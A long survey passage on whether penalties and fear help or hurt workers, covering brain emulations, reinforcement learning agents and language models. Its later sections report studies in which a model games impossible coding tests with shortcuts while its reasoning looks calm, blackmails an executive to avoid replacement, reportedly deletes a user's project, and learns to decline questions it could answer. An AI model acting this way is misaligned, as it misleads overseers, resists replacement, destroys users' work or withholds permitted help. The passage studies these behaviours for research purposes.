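Skipping plans that begin badly is a reasonable rule of thumb. A plan that starts with a 140-point loss needs large gains later to catch up, so a planner that knows nothing else about it will usually do better to consider other plans. In the three-move problem, stopping at the first loss nearly halves the work. Safer methods skip a plan only if it cannot be the best, but they take more computing and need information that planners rarely have. A designed mind would therefore still have to prune, though it might prune more cleverly than people do and stop less readily when a mistake would have serious consequences.

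The rule works badly where good plans tend to start with a loss, as they often do in research. Suppose an em could make a program run twice as fast by rewriting it, but would have nothing to show for the first three days. Under a daily quota, it would be punished with pain on each of those evenings. The em may stop considering the plan when it foresees the first punishment. Or it may think the plan through and decide that the rewrite isn't worth the pain, which would be a sound decision for the em. The owner loses the rewrite in both cases, and no drug or edited receptor would change that. Judging the em once a month would help, but it would also delay the punishment for bad decisions, which makes punishment less effective.

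### Which costs could an owner remove?

The costs of fear probably have both kinds of source, and an owner could do much more about some than others.

| Cost | Probable source | What an owner could try | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory weakens under acute stress | brain chemistry | edit the receptors | the edit may remove a useful workaround |
| Habits and fears build up over months | changes in connections between neurons | reset the em to an earlier copy | the em forgets what it has learned since |
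| Some people react much more strongly than others | genes and experience | select copies that stay flexible | the calmest may not be the most able |
| The em thinks about the threat | limited computation | provide more computing | the owner has to pay for it |
| The em ignores plans that begin with a loss | limited computation | judge the work less often | the threat becomes weaker |

Some evidence suggests that natural selection could act on this response. As its title indicates, *A Deletion Variant of the α2b-Adrenoceptor Modulates the Stress-Induced Shift* (2017) links a difference in one gene to how far stress pushes people towards habit.

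If the first three kinds of harm account for most of the total, the case that punishment is inefficient is much weaker. In the earlier example of a worker who was already trying hard, a threat raised effort by 5% but lowered output by 5.5%. An edited em would still have to check whether it was on course to meet its quota, but this might take only a minute an hour, or 1.7% of its time. With the same 5% rise in effort, its output would rise by about 3% (1.05 × 0.983 = 1.03).

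This assumes that the owner can remove the effects of fear and keep the motivation. The people who took propranolol still disliked the ice water, but nobody tested whether they would have worked as hard to avoid it. Dwelling on a punishment may be part of why people work to prevent it. An owner with such precise control over a brain could probably also make an em want to do the work, or could copy docile people, as Caplan proposed, and in either case the threat would add little.

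More computing would help with some of the remaining drawbacks, since part of the em's mind could watch for danger while the rest worked. It would help much less with pruning, because with two choices at each step, doubling the computing lets a planner look only one step further ahead. With ten choices, looking one more step ahead takes ten times as much computing.

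## Do large penalties make reinforcement learning agents overcautious?

Nobody can edit an em yet, but software agents without hormones already learn from penalties. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number for each one, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher numbers. If large penalties make such an agent worse at its task, part of the case against punishment does not depend on fear.

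### How an agent learns from numbers

A reward is the number the agent receives after an action, and a penalty is a reward below zero. For each action, the agent also keeps a value estimate, which is its current guess at how much reward the action will bring. After each try, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward it has just received:

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + \text{step size} \times (\text{reward} - \text{old estimate})$$

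If the estimate is 5, the step size is 0.1 and the reward is 10, the new estimate is 5 + 0.1 × (10 − 5) = 5.5. When an action also affects what can happen later, as a move in a game does, the agent adds the estimated value of what follows to the reward, usually giving less weight to more distant rewards.

A greedy agent always chooses the action with the highest estimate. It may never discover that a low estimate is wrong, so designers also make agents explore by trying actions with uncertain results to learn about them. The simplest way is to act at random some of the time. In *Self Punishment and Reward Backfill for Deep Q-Learning*, Bonyadi, Wang and Ziaei (2020) had agents first play Atari video games entirely at random, then gradually reduced the share of random moves to one in ten.

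### What the minus sign means

A negative reward need not involve suffering. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, considers an agent with a fixed lifetime whose rewards are all zero or less. Suppose it makes 100 decisions and receives between −1 and 0 for each. Adding 2 to every reward makes them all positive and raises the total by 200 whatever the agent does, so the best choices stay the same. Tomasik finds it absurd that this change could turn suffering into happiness. He thinks it may matter more whether an agent is trying to get away from something, but that can be unclear. A program that balances a pole could be seeking a balanced pole or avoiding a fallen one. He doesn't claim that today's learning programs cannot suffer, and he gives them a very small moral weight.

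Adding a constant to every reward does matter when the agent can affect how long the task lasts. If an agent loses 1 point for every step in a maze, it does better to leave after 10 steps than after 30. If 2 is added to every reward, each step earns a point, so the agent does better to keep wandering. A penalty at every step can also make failure the better option. A robot that loses a point every second until it falls into a pit may learn to jump in, much as some animals learned to end sessions that delivered both food and shock.

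### Giving up after one bad result

Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 1, and the agent knows this. A risky action gives a reward of 10 nine times in ten and a penalty otherwise. The agent's estimate for the risky action starts at 5, and its step size is 0.1. The first time it tries the risky action, it happens to get the penalty.

| Penalty | True average of risky action | Estimate after one penalty | Greedy agent's next choice |
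|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 20) = 7 | 5 + 0.1 × (−20 − 5) = 2.5 | risky |
| −50 | (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 50) = 4 | 5 + 0.1 × (−50 − 5) = −0.5 | safe |

With the larger penalty, the agent is overcautious because it gives up an action whose average reward, even counting the penalties, is four times that of the safe one. If the penalty were −100, the risky action would lose a point on average and the agent would be right to drop it. The agent has to incur a loss before it avoids an action, whereas people who prune their plans stop thinking about an option because they foresee a loss.

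The agent may still give up the risky action after a few early successes. One penalty of −50 in the first four tries is enough to make it quit, and the chance of that is about 34%. Even if its estimate has climbed close to 10, two such penalties in a row will bring the estimate below zero. Two in a row occur within about 110 tries on average, so a greedy agent with this step size will eventually settle for the safe action.

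Exploration helps the agent recover. Two lucky tries would raise the estimate from −0.5 to about 1.5, enough to make the risky action its first choice again. If the agent chooses at random between the two actions on one turn in ten, it will need about 40 turns to make those two tries. A smaller step size also helps. At 0.01, the penalty of −50 lowers the estimate only from 5 to 4.45, though the agent also learns more slowly from every other outcome.

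The underlying problem is that the agent discovers when it has overestimated an action, because it keeps trying it, but not when it has underestimated one, because it stops. Jerker Denrell and James March called this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) shows that the effect occurs even if the learner only tries the action less often, rather than giving it up completely. It also cites work that uses the effect to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are.

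Agents can also become overcautious without large penalties. *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (2022) considers an agent that usually picks whichever of two actions it estimates to be better. One action always gives a reward of 0, and the other gives a random reward between −1 and 1, so both have the same average. The agent ends up choosing the certain action almost all the time, although nobody programmed it to avoid risk. A large penalty makes this problem worse, because a single bad result can push the agent's estimate of a good action too low.

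### Language models that play safe

In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a small language model to write social media posts about news articles. It earned rewards, typically between 0.1 and 0.8, for posts that resembled successful ones. In the first long run, the model wrote varied posts for about 80 training steps. After step 100, all eight of its attempts at a post were just the same title and link.

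Krishnan and Evans added penalties for sameness, and the model began repeating phrases within a post. After they added penalties for that too, the combined penalties on one post could outweigh any reward it was likely to earn. The model then began echoing familiar text, including its own instructions. The researchers concluded that it was avoiding penalties instead of pursuing rewards, and cut the penalties by 60–75%.

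This is a plausible case of overcaution but weak evidence for it. The paper gives the largest combined penalty as −0.85 in one place and −2.8 in another. The instructions were also reworded and other changes made, so the smaller penalties may not explain all of the improvement. The first collapse may also have had a different cause. The training method compared each post with the others in its batch, so once all eight were identical, the rewards could not favour a better one.

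Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, ran a better-controlled test in which language models could answer a question or say "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1 point, an admission of ignorance earned 0, and a wrong answer cost a penalty λ. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is greater than

$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

A penalty of 1 requires more than 50% confidence, and a penalty of 20 requires more than 95%. The models were trained on logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth.

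| Penalty for a wrong answer | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| 0 | answered almost everything, with about 15% wrong |
| 1, 2 or 5 | declined 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones, with under 2% wrong |
| 10 | declined 97% of easy puzzles at one stage, then recovered to about 10% |
| 20 | declined everything |

Declining more puzzles makes sense when mistakes carry a larger penalty, so the last row alone doesn't prove overcaution. But Mohamadi and colleagues also scored the model trained with a penalty of 10 as if the penalty were 20. It averaged 0.56 points per puzzle, while a model that declines every puzzle gets 0. The model trained with a penalty of 20 had therefore missed a much better strategy under its own scoring rule.

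The costs of caution are easier to see on school competition maths. With no penalty, a larger model got 88.6% of problems right and 11.4% wrong. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers to 6.25% and cost only one percentage point of correct ones. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model then declined about a third of the problems and got only about 63% right. (All these penalties acted during training. Merely stating a penalty in the prompt hardly changed how often 11 leading models declined to answer.)

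### Why a model can get stuck

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a model can stop answering questions it could still get right. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 4. The model has a 90% chance of being right on two fifths of its questions and a 20% chance on the rest. Answering an easier question earns 0.5 points on average, but answering a harder one loses 3, so answering everything loses 1.6 points per question. Training then lowers the model's general tendency to answer, including on the easier questions.

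The model should later learn that the easier questions are worth answering. But if it answers with probability *p*, the training signal from the rewards is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers one time in a hundred. Developers often add a second signal that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour, but that signal shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile the average reward rises from −1.6 towards 0, so the developer's chart shows steady improvement.

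Training made a model with 1.5 billion parameters stop answering questions that it could demonstrably still solve within ten steps. In a single run, a larger model eventually started answering again. Che and colleagues avoided this problem by making the model always answer and state its confidence. They rewarded correct answers and accurate confidence, and filtered out low-confidence answers only when the model was in use. Models trained this way answered more questions and got more of them right.

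A common training method can also cancel the effect of a penalty's size. It compares several attempts at the same question and divides each reward by the spread of rewards in the group. If the model answers in only one of eight attempts and is wrong, that attempt scores −2.65 whether the penalty was 1 or 20. The model then learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% confident, even if the intended threshold was 95%. Mohamadi and colleagues used a version without this division, so the size of their penalties could affect what the model learned.

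A penalty can also reduce caution if it applies to cautious behavior, such as declining to answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports an experiment that used both answerable and unanswerable questions. Without a penalty for declining answerable questions, the model declined many of them and its accuracy on them dropped sharply. Adding the penalty restored much of the lost accuracy, and a penalty of 1 worked better than one of 0.5.

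### When lower rewards encourage exploration

Penalties can make an agent explore more if they apply to everything it does. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) showed in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* that subtracting a constant from every reward has the same effect as raising the agent's starting estimates of each action's value. If those estimates are zero and every reward is negative, each action looks worse once the agent has tried it, so the agent moves on to one it hasn't tried.

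We can see this by changing the rewards in the earlier example and starting both estimates at zero. Subtract 11 from every reward, so that the safe action pays −10 and the risky one pays −1 or −61. If the first risky try goes badly, its estimate falls to −6.1. The agent then switches to the safe action, whose estimate falls to −1, then −1.9. After nine safe choices it is below −6.1, so the agent tries the risky action again. If we instead add 60 to every original reward, every reward is positive, and a greedy agent never switches from whichever action it tries first.

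This early optimism is temporary, however. Once the safe action's estimate has settled near −10, a few bad results from the risky action can still make the agent abandon it.

Sun and colleagues tested the idea in a maze where the only reward was 1 point for reaching the far corner. The agent learned faster when they subtracted a constant from its reward than when they gave it a bonus for visiting unfamiliar squares. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward also helped in five other tasks, including getting an underpowered car up a hill. A positive bonus for novelty did worse than no bonus, but it became useful when they shifted it below zero. A constant penalty also favours finishing sooner in a task that ends at the goal, so some of the benefit may have come from that rather than from exploration.

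The opposite shift, adding a constant to every reward, is better when an agent has to learn from old records and cannot try anything new. It improved performance because it made the agent avoid actions that were not in the records.

### Moderate penalties for robots and game players

Vargas, Andjelic and Barati Farimani (2020), in *Effects of Sparse Rewards of Different Magnitudes in the Speed of Learning*, trained a simulated robot arm to slide an object to a target. The arm lost 1 point at each step until the object reached the target. During training, they also imposed extra penalties at random, which carried no information about what the arm had done wrong.

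Extra penalties improved the robot's success rate in later tests, but the best frequency depended on their size. Penalties of 1 point helped more as they became more frequent. Penalties of 5 points before the object reached the target worked best on about half the steps, and more frequent ones made the robot worse. Penalties of 10 points worked best at the lowest frequency tested. Random bonuses of 1 point slowed learning, and when they were frequent, the robot arguably stopped learning.

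Random penalties could help a robot, which is surprising because random shocks made Seligman and Maier's dogs passive. One of the best settings took another point off every step, similar to the downward shifts that Sun and colleagues studied. But every training run used the same random seed, which fixes the chance events in training, so some of the differences between settings may be due to luck.

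In many Atari games, a player gets zero points for losing, the same as for an ordinary move. Bonyadi and colleagues therefore added a penalty for the end of a game and tested values of 1, 10, 50, 100 and 200 on eight games. Penalties of 1 and 10 ranked best overall, and a penalty of 1 brought the largest average improvement. The researchers suggest that big penalties may change the agent's estimates so much that learning becomes slow or unstable.

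They then tested a penalty of 1 on 30 games, along with a method that gives earlier moves some credit for later rewards. Performance improved in 26 games for the oldest of three learning programs and in 19 for each of the two newer ones, but in some games it fell by as much as half. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the player can be trapped between enemies well before the game ends, so a penalty on the last move may come too late to show which move was the mistake.

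Bonyadi and colleagues also offer a proof that the penalty never changes which strategy is best. They reason that every game ends, so every strategy incurs the penalty once. But they overlook that their agents counted each step for 1% less than the one before, so delaying the end of the game makes the penalty smaller. This gives the agent a reason to survive even if it scores fewer points.

### Learning only from wrong answers

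*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that penalties need not make a learner rigid. Psychologists would call its "negative reinforcement" punishment, because it makes wrong answers less frequent. The researchers had a language model attempt 7,500 maths problems, eight times each. One version then learned only from its correct attempts and another only from its wrong ones.

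The table gives the percentage of test problems each version solved in a single attempt and the percentage it solved at least once in 256 attempts. The second measure shows whether the model still produces a variety of approaches. AIME is a difficult American math competition.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
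| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (a standard method) | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |

The version that learned only from mistakes improved nearly as much on the first attempt as the version that learned from both mistakes and successes, and it could still solve as wide a range of MATH problems as before training. Its lead on AIME with 256 attempts is less impressive, because the competition has only 30 problems and this version solved two more than the untrained model.

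Zhu and colleagues explain the result through the way each kind of training moves probability between possible next steps. Suppose a model is about to begin a solution and has one wrong opening and two good ones to choose from. A single update, using their formula, might change the probabilities like this:

| Opening | Before | After a penalty for the wrong one | After a reward for the first good one |
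|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 50% | 41% | 44% |
| First good one | 30% | 36% | 37% |
| Second good one | 20% | 23% | 19% |

The penalty makes both good openings more likely, while the reward makes the second one less likely. After many such rewards, the model would be left with a single approach. Training on mistakes also stops by itself once the model no longer makes them.

Training with penalties alone works only because the model already assigns a reasonable probability to good openings. Zhu and colleagues say that penalties refined what the model knew without teaching it new behaviour. Nearly all their experiments used one family of models that were already good at maths. Performance declined after several hundred steps of penalties alone, but adding rewards for correct answers at a tenth of the usual weight prevented this.

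*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that models learn more from near misses than from random wrong answers. It proposes training one model to produce plausible mistakes for another to learn from.

The maths model also had no safe option, since an empty or evasive answer would have counted as wrong, whereas the models that Mohamadi and colleagues trained could always avoid a penalty by saying "I don't know". This suggests that a large penalty for failure can teach a digital worker to do nothing if doing nothing is not penalised.

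### Keeping rewards and penalties apart

An ordinary agent combines good and bad results in a single estimate. Its estimate for the risky action with a penalty of −50 should settle around 4, the same as for an action that always gives a reward of 4. Some agents estimate reward and punishment separately, partly because brain research suggests that the two act through separate but connected systems. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Uchibe, 2026) describes one such design, called MaxPain, and develops a successor.

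MaxPain's reward side learns only from positive rewards and values each situation as if the agent will make the best choices later. Its punishment side learns only from penalties and values each situation as if the agent will make the worst choices. If a corridor leads to a spot where one move hits a wall and another doesn't, the corridor would count as safe for an agent expected to choose well. The punishment side marks it as dangerous because the agent could still hit the wall at the end. The agent both seeks rewards and avoids penalties, and the designer can adjust the balance. According to Wang and Uchibe, designs of this kind can learn faster early on and explore more safely.

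An agent that estimates rewards and penalties separately can still be overcautious. In the earlier example, suppose the reward estimate for the risky action starts at 5 and the penalty estimate at 0. After a penalty of −50, they become 4.5 and −5. An agent that adds them gets −0.5 and gives up as before. An agent that gives the penalty estimate half weight gets 2 and tries again. But it would also give real dangers only half weight, so the designer still has to decide how much caution is right.

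In MaxPain, the two sides learn separately, and the agent combines them only when it chooses an action. In the 2026 successor, each side also influences how the other learns. The reward side starts from the cautious side's probabilities for each action, then adjusts them towards higher rewards. Suppose the rewards alone would make a short cut twice as likely as a detour, but the cautious side would make the detour four times as likely as the short cut. Multiplying the two ratios makes the detour twice as likely as the short cut. The cautious side, in turn, takes account of the actions the reward side favours.

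Wang and Uchibe tested this design on a simulated wheeled robot in three mazes. The robot gained 5 points for reaching the goal and lost 0.5 for each collision. In the hardest maze, a standard agent with a single set of estimates took the longest routes and had the most collisions. The new design took routes of competitive length and had a steadier collision rate than an earlier version of MaxPain, although it learned a little more slowly at first. Wang and Uchibe tuned the new design's settings for these experiments but took the other programs' settings from earlier work, which may have favoured the new design.

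Linking the two sides also created a problem early in training, when the reward side could become confident before it had learned much. In a simpler maze, this kept warnings about collisions from spreading, and the agent took risky shortcuts. Wang and Uchibe fixed this by adding some randomness to what each side passed to the other. They also stored experiences of reward and punishment separately, because the cautious side often dominated the agent's choices and the agent rarely met the dangers it needed to learn about.

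## Do threats and fear-like states change how language models work?

The agents that played games and crossed mazes learned only from rewards and penalties. Language models also learn from human writing, much of it about frightened people, so a threat in words might change what they do. They are also easy to experiment on, because a researcher can ask a model the same question many times with a threat and many times without one, a comparison missing from Caplan's trial of copies.

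### Why a model might act as if afraid

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in text that people wrote. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) argue that representing emotions helps the model make these predictions, because a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one. In the next stage, post-training, developers teach the model to play a helpful assistant. They can't specify how the assistant should behave in every situation, so the model relies on what it learned about people in the situations they didn't cover. If a user threatens the assistant, the model may produce what a threatened person would write.

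This does not show that the model feels anything, just as a novelist can write a frightened character without being afraid. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour modelled on emotional people and driven by internal representations of emotion, and they stress that it does not imply experience. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) accepts that models have a limited form of emotional organisation but argues that this differs from a lasting emotional character. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) reviews the same research alongside two other claims that language models have a working equivalent of pleasure or pain. Someone who cares only about a model's output can ask whether these states change it without settling whether the model feels anything.

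### Threats in the prompt

Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, has said that "models tend to do better if you threaten them". Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?*, tested this on five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions and 100 engineering questions, each 25 times with each of nine prompts.

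One prompt contained only the question. Four others added a threat to punch the model, report it to human resources, kick a puppy, or shut it down and replace it. Two offered a tip of either a thousand or a trillion dollars, and one added that the answer mattered for the user's career. The last told the model to play someone who needed money for their mother's cancer treatment, whose predecessor "was killed" for careless work, and who could earn a billion dollars.

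None of the additions reliably helped. Each question set had 40 comparisons with the plain question, of which about two would be statistically significant by chance. Five were significant on the science questions and 10 on the engineering questions. Some of these were losses that occurred because the shutdown threat was written as an email, and the Gemini models sometimes discussed the email instead of answering the question. The cancer story raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on the engineering questions by almost 10 percentage points, but it did nothing similar for the other models, and it combined a threat with an enormous reward. On single questions, accuracy rose by up to 36 points or fell by up to 35, and there was no way to predict which questions would benefit.

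Brin's remark is therefore wrong as a general rule for these models, although a threat might still help a particular model with a particular task. The results don't support Hanson either, since most threats did no harm. But a threat to kick a puppy is hardly credible, and a model answering one multiple-choice question has little chance to change its approach or hide a mistake. The newest of the five models dates from April 2025, so the experiment also provides little evidence about agents that now work on a problem for hours.

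### Frightened wording and simple arithmetic

Users can also write emotional prompts that contain no threats. In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) rewrote 900 arithmetic and science problems in six emotional tones while keeping every quantity the same. One original problem asks how far Elvis ends up from home if he drives west for 5 hours and then east for 8, at 18 miles an hour. The answer is 54 miles. In the disgusted version, his speed is "pathetic" and both trips are "nauseating". A small model solved the original but answered 234 to the disgusted version, which is the total distance he drove.

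Across 18 models, emotional wording usually lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points. Disgust lowered it the most (6.4 points on average), followed by fear (5.2), while joy lowered it by only 1.9. Dokme and colleagues also had another program rewrite the emotional versions in a neutral tone. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on one set of school arithmetic problems.

| Models | Original | Emotional | Made neutral again |
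|---|---|---|---|
| 12 open models, 1 to 72 billion parameters | 78.6 | 73.5 | 77.4 |
| 6 leading models | 96.5 | 94.2 | 95.0 |
| GPT-5.4, the newest tested | 97.0 | 95.8 | 95.8 |

In the open models, neutral wording restored about three quarters of the loss, so the emotion probably caused most of it. Paraphrases without emotion and bureaucratic or archaic language made no consistent difference. The leading models had a much smaller loss, and neutral wording restored only about a third of it, and none for GPT-5.4. Some of that loss may have come from the rewriting itself. The effect is smaller in stronger models, so it may be smaller still in the leading models of late 2026, which Dokme and colleagues did not test.

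The errors partly resemble the effects of worry on human attention. In four small models, a classifier attributed 30% of the errors on emotional problems to attention drawn away from key numbers, compared with 4.5% of the errors on the original problems. But the emotion was in the problems, and nobody had threatened the models. Disgusting descriptions with no emotional words also lowered scores by about 3.5 points, so vivid content may distract a model even without fear.

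### The "desperate" vector

Sofroniew and colleagues looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model when they studied it, for something closer to a fearful state. They had the model write short stories about characters who felt a particular emotion, with 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotion words. Then they fed the stories back to the model and recorded its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers at each word. For desperation, they calculated:

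$$v_{\text{desperate}} = \text{average activity for desperate stories} - \text{average activity for all emotions}$$

The researchers removed patterns that also appear in neutral text and called the result an emotion vector. This vector is a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to an emotion concept. Researchers can measure how strongly the activity points in that direction, or "steer" the model by adding some of the vector to that activity as the model runs.

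The vectors track more than emotional words. In one test, a user reported taking a painkiller and asked for advice. The researchers changed only the dose in the message. As they raised it to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector became less active.

According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research by the company that makes Claude, the "desperate" vector also affects how the model handles failure. The researchers gave the model programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. One task was to write a function that sums a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The model's first solution was correct but too slow. It then found that the test lists shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would give wrong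 sums for other lists. The "desperate" vector rose with each failed attempt, peaked as the model considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed.

Adding the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more often, and adding the "calm" vector made it cheat less, so the vectors influence the behaviour. Reducing "calm" led to outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much as reducing "calm" did, but the model's written reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical. In those cases, someone checking the reasoning for signs of panic would find none, and the program would still pass its tests.

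The results for other emotions complicate the picture. In a second test, an early version of the model played an office assistant who learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. It resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, reports that steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised this to 72%, while steering the opposite way cut it to zero. But *reducing* "nervous" also made blackmail more common, as if nervousness had been holding the model back. An owner who removed every fear-like state might therefore end up with a bolder cheat. (The released version of the model rarely resorts to blackmail.)

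These experiments measured honesty more than ability. The programming tasks were impossible as set, so they can't show whether desperation makes a model worse at problems it could solve. The researchers also changed the model's internal activity directly instead of threatening it. However, the desperation vector rose without their intervention when the model kept failing and when it was minutes from being replaced, and a harsh quota could easily create both conditions.

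Emotion vectors also differ from chronic stress in people because they mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current passage. Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign of a lasting mood in the model's activity. Frightening text from earlier in a conversation remains available to the model, but starting a new conversation would remove it.

### Steering smaller models

Several studies have steered emotions in smaller models to see how their work changes. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They separately adjusted the emotion's valence (how pleasant it is), arousal, and dominance (the sense of being in control), each on a scale from −10 to 10. Fear has low valence, high arousal and low dominance.

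When the model worked as an agent, planning and carrying out tasks in several steps, its success rose and then fell as each of the three qualities increased. Success peaked at a valence of −3, an arousal of 3 and a dominance of 3, where it was 16%, 17% and 28% higher, respectively, than at neutral settings. Mildly negative valence and mildly raised arousal, two components of fear, therefore seemed to help, while a lack of control did not. That loosely matches the research on controllable shock, but Sun and colleagues did not combine the three settings to produce fear. They also picked the best of several settings after seeing the results, which exaggerates the gains. Strong steering can disrupt a model whatever the emotion, so emotion may not explain all of the decline at the extremes.

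Steering a model in a random direction helps test whether an effect is specific to an emotion. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) steered models, mostly with under 5 billion parameters, as they made choices about cooperation, trust and bidding. The models' choices changed, but often not in the ways people's would, and random steering seems to have changed them about as much. When the smallest Llama model reasoned step by step, steering towards emotions moved its choices by an average of 0.39 of the possible range, compared with 0.40 for random directions. Steering towards fear also rarely made a model name fear as its current emotion. These results show that small models are easy to disturb, but they provide little evidence about how fear affects them.

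Anxious people can often protect their performance by taking longer, but in 18 of the 23 models that Lin and colleagues compared, reasoning step by step made choices shift more under steering. A small early bias may grow as the model builds on its own reasoning. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) also warns that ordinary emotional context can alter a series of decisions by an agent, even when no one is trying to manipulate it.

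*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) provides better evidence of an effect specific to fear. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small and fairly old model that reads images, judged from photographs whether buildings were unsafe after an earthquake. Zhou derived a fear direction from emotional scenes that showed no structural damage, then added it while the model assessed 65 buildings.

| | Without steering | With fear added |
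|---|---|---|
| Unsafe buildings it flagged | 10 of 37 | 28 of 37 |
| Other buildings it wrongly flagged | 0 of 28 | 10 of 28 |
| Ability to tell the two apart (*d*′) | 1.52 | 1.03 |

A happiness direction and a random one had no clear effect on how many unsafe buildings the model flagged. Fear made the model more likely to call a building unsafe, but no better at recognising damage. Total mistakes still fell from 27 to 19, which is an improvement if missing an unsafe building is at least as bad as closing a safe one. Fear also appeared to reduce the model's ability to tell safe and unsafe buildings apart, measured by *d*′, but this is less certain. The random direction lowered *d*′ slightly more than fear did, although it added only two false alarms, so with so few buildings a small change in the model's answers can shift *d*′ noticeably.

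Caution helps in inspecting buildings for much the same reasons as it does in deleting a company's database, but Zhou's model also started out flagging far too few unsafe buildings. Fear would help less if a model already flagged most of them, and it would still cause false alarms.

### Models that break down after repeated rejection

Some models write as if distressed even without steering. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models puzzles with no solution, or ordinary questions such as the capital of France, and then repeatedly told them they were wrong. This resembles Hiroto and Seligman's experiment, in which students received feedback unrelated to their answers. A second model rated the distress in each reply from 0 to 10.

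The average score of Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, rose from 1.5 in its first reply to 5.5 in its eighth. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations scored 5 or higher, compared with under 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Some replies were politely self-critical, while others broke down into capital letters and repeated sad faces. Gemini 2.5 Flash also criticised itself heavily, and in one conversation refused to respond to any further rejection.

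Post-training seems to explain much of the difference. Before post-training, the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo model families expressed similar amounts of distress when they continued the same text. Post-training increased expressed distress in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo. The response to rejection therefore depends on how developers train a model, and is not an unavoidable result of learning from human writing.

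Soligo and colleagues then trained Gemma to prefer calm replies to distressed ones, using 280 pairs of replies to number puzzles. The share of replies scoring 5 or higher fell from 35% to 0.3%. The drop extended to other kinds of question, and performance on tests of mathematics, science and reasoning did not decline. Measurements inside the model suggested that its representations of negative emotion had also weakened, so the training had probably done more than stop the model from expressing them. But the training helped less when the model had to continue text that was already highly distressed, and 38% of those continuations still scored 5 or higher.

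At least in Gemma, good performance on those tests evidently did not require distress. The study provides less evidence on whether distress makes work worse, because it mostly scored emotional language and many of the puzzles had no right answer. Gemini has reportedly deleted a user's whole project after an apparent crisis of self-worth. That would be serious harm, but anecdotes can't establish how often this happens or whether despair caused the deletion.

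### Could simulated suffering improve judgement?

Mopgar (2026), in *Emotional Cost Functions for AI Safety*, proposes the opposite approach, in which agents carry something like suffering from their mistakes. The idea was partly inspired by patients with damage to the front of the brain, who could still reason but could not feel the consequences of their choices and made disastrous decisions in everyday life. Mopgar argues that a numerical penalty captures the size of a loss but not its meaning, so the agent learns to avoid too much.

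In Mopgar's system, a language model writes a first-person account of each loss and adds it to a running life story, which every later prompt includes. Before acting, the model must describe what it "carries" and how much dread it has. Mopgar calls this functional suffering but does not claim that the model feels it.

The main test used three agents with the same history of losing $8,000 and then $30,000 on risky trades. One read only the amounts and penalty scores, one read a plain description of what had gone wrong, and one had the life story. Mopgar then offered each agent a dangerous trade and a moderate one, ten times each. All three always refused the dangerous trade, but they differed on the moderate one:

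| What the agent had | Took a smaller position | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Plain description | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Life story with suffering | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The plain description did just as well as the suffering, although Mopgar emphasises the contrast between the first and last rows. The agent given only numbers had no information about the causes of its losses, a failed drug trial and a sudden reversal in a technology stock, so it could not distinguish the moderate trade from those cases. Information probably explains the result better than suffering does. The penalties were also only text in the prompt and were not used to train the agent through reinforcement, so the experiment does not test numerical penalties in the usual sense. Mopgar also counted taking part in the moderate trade as correct without checking whether it would have made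 money.

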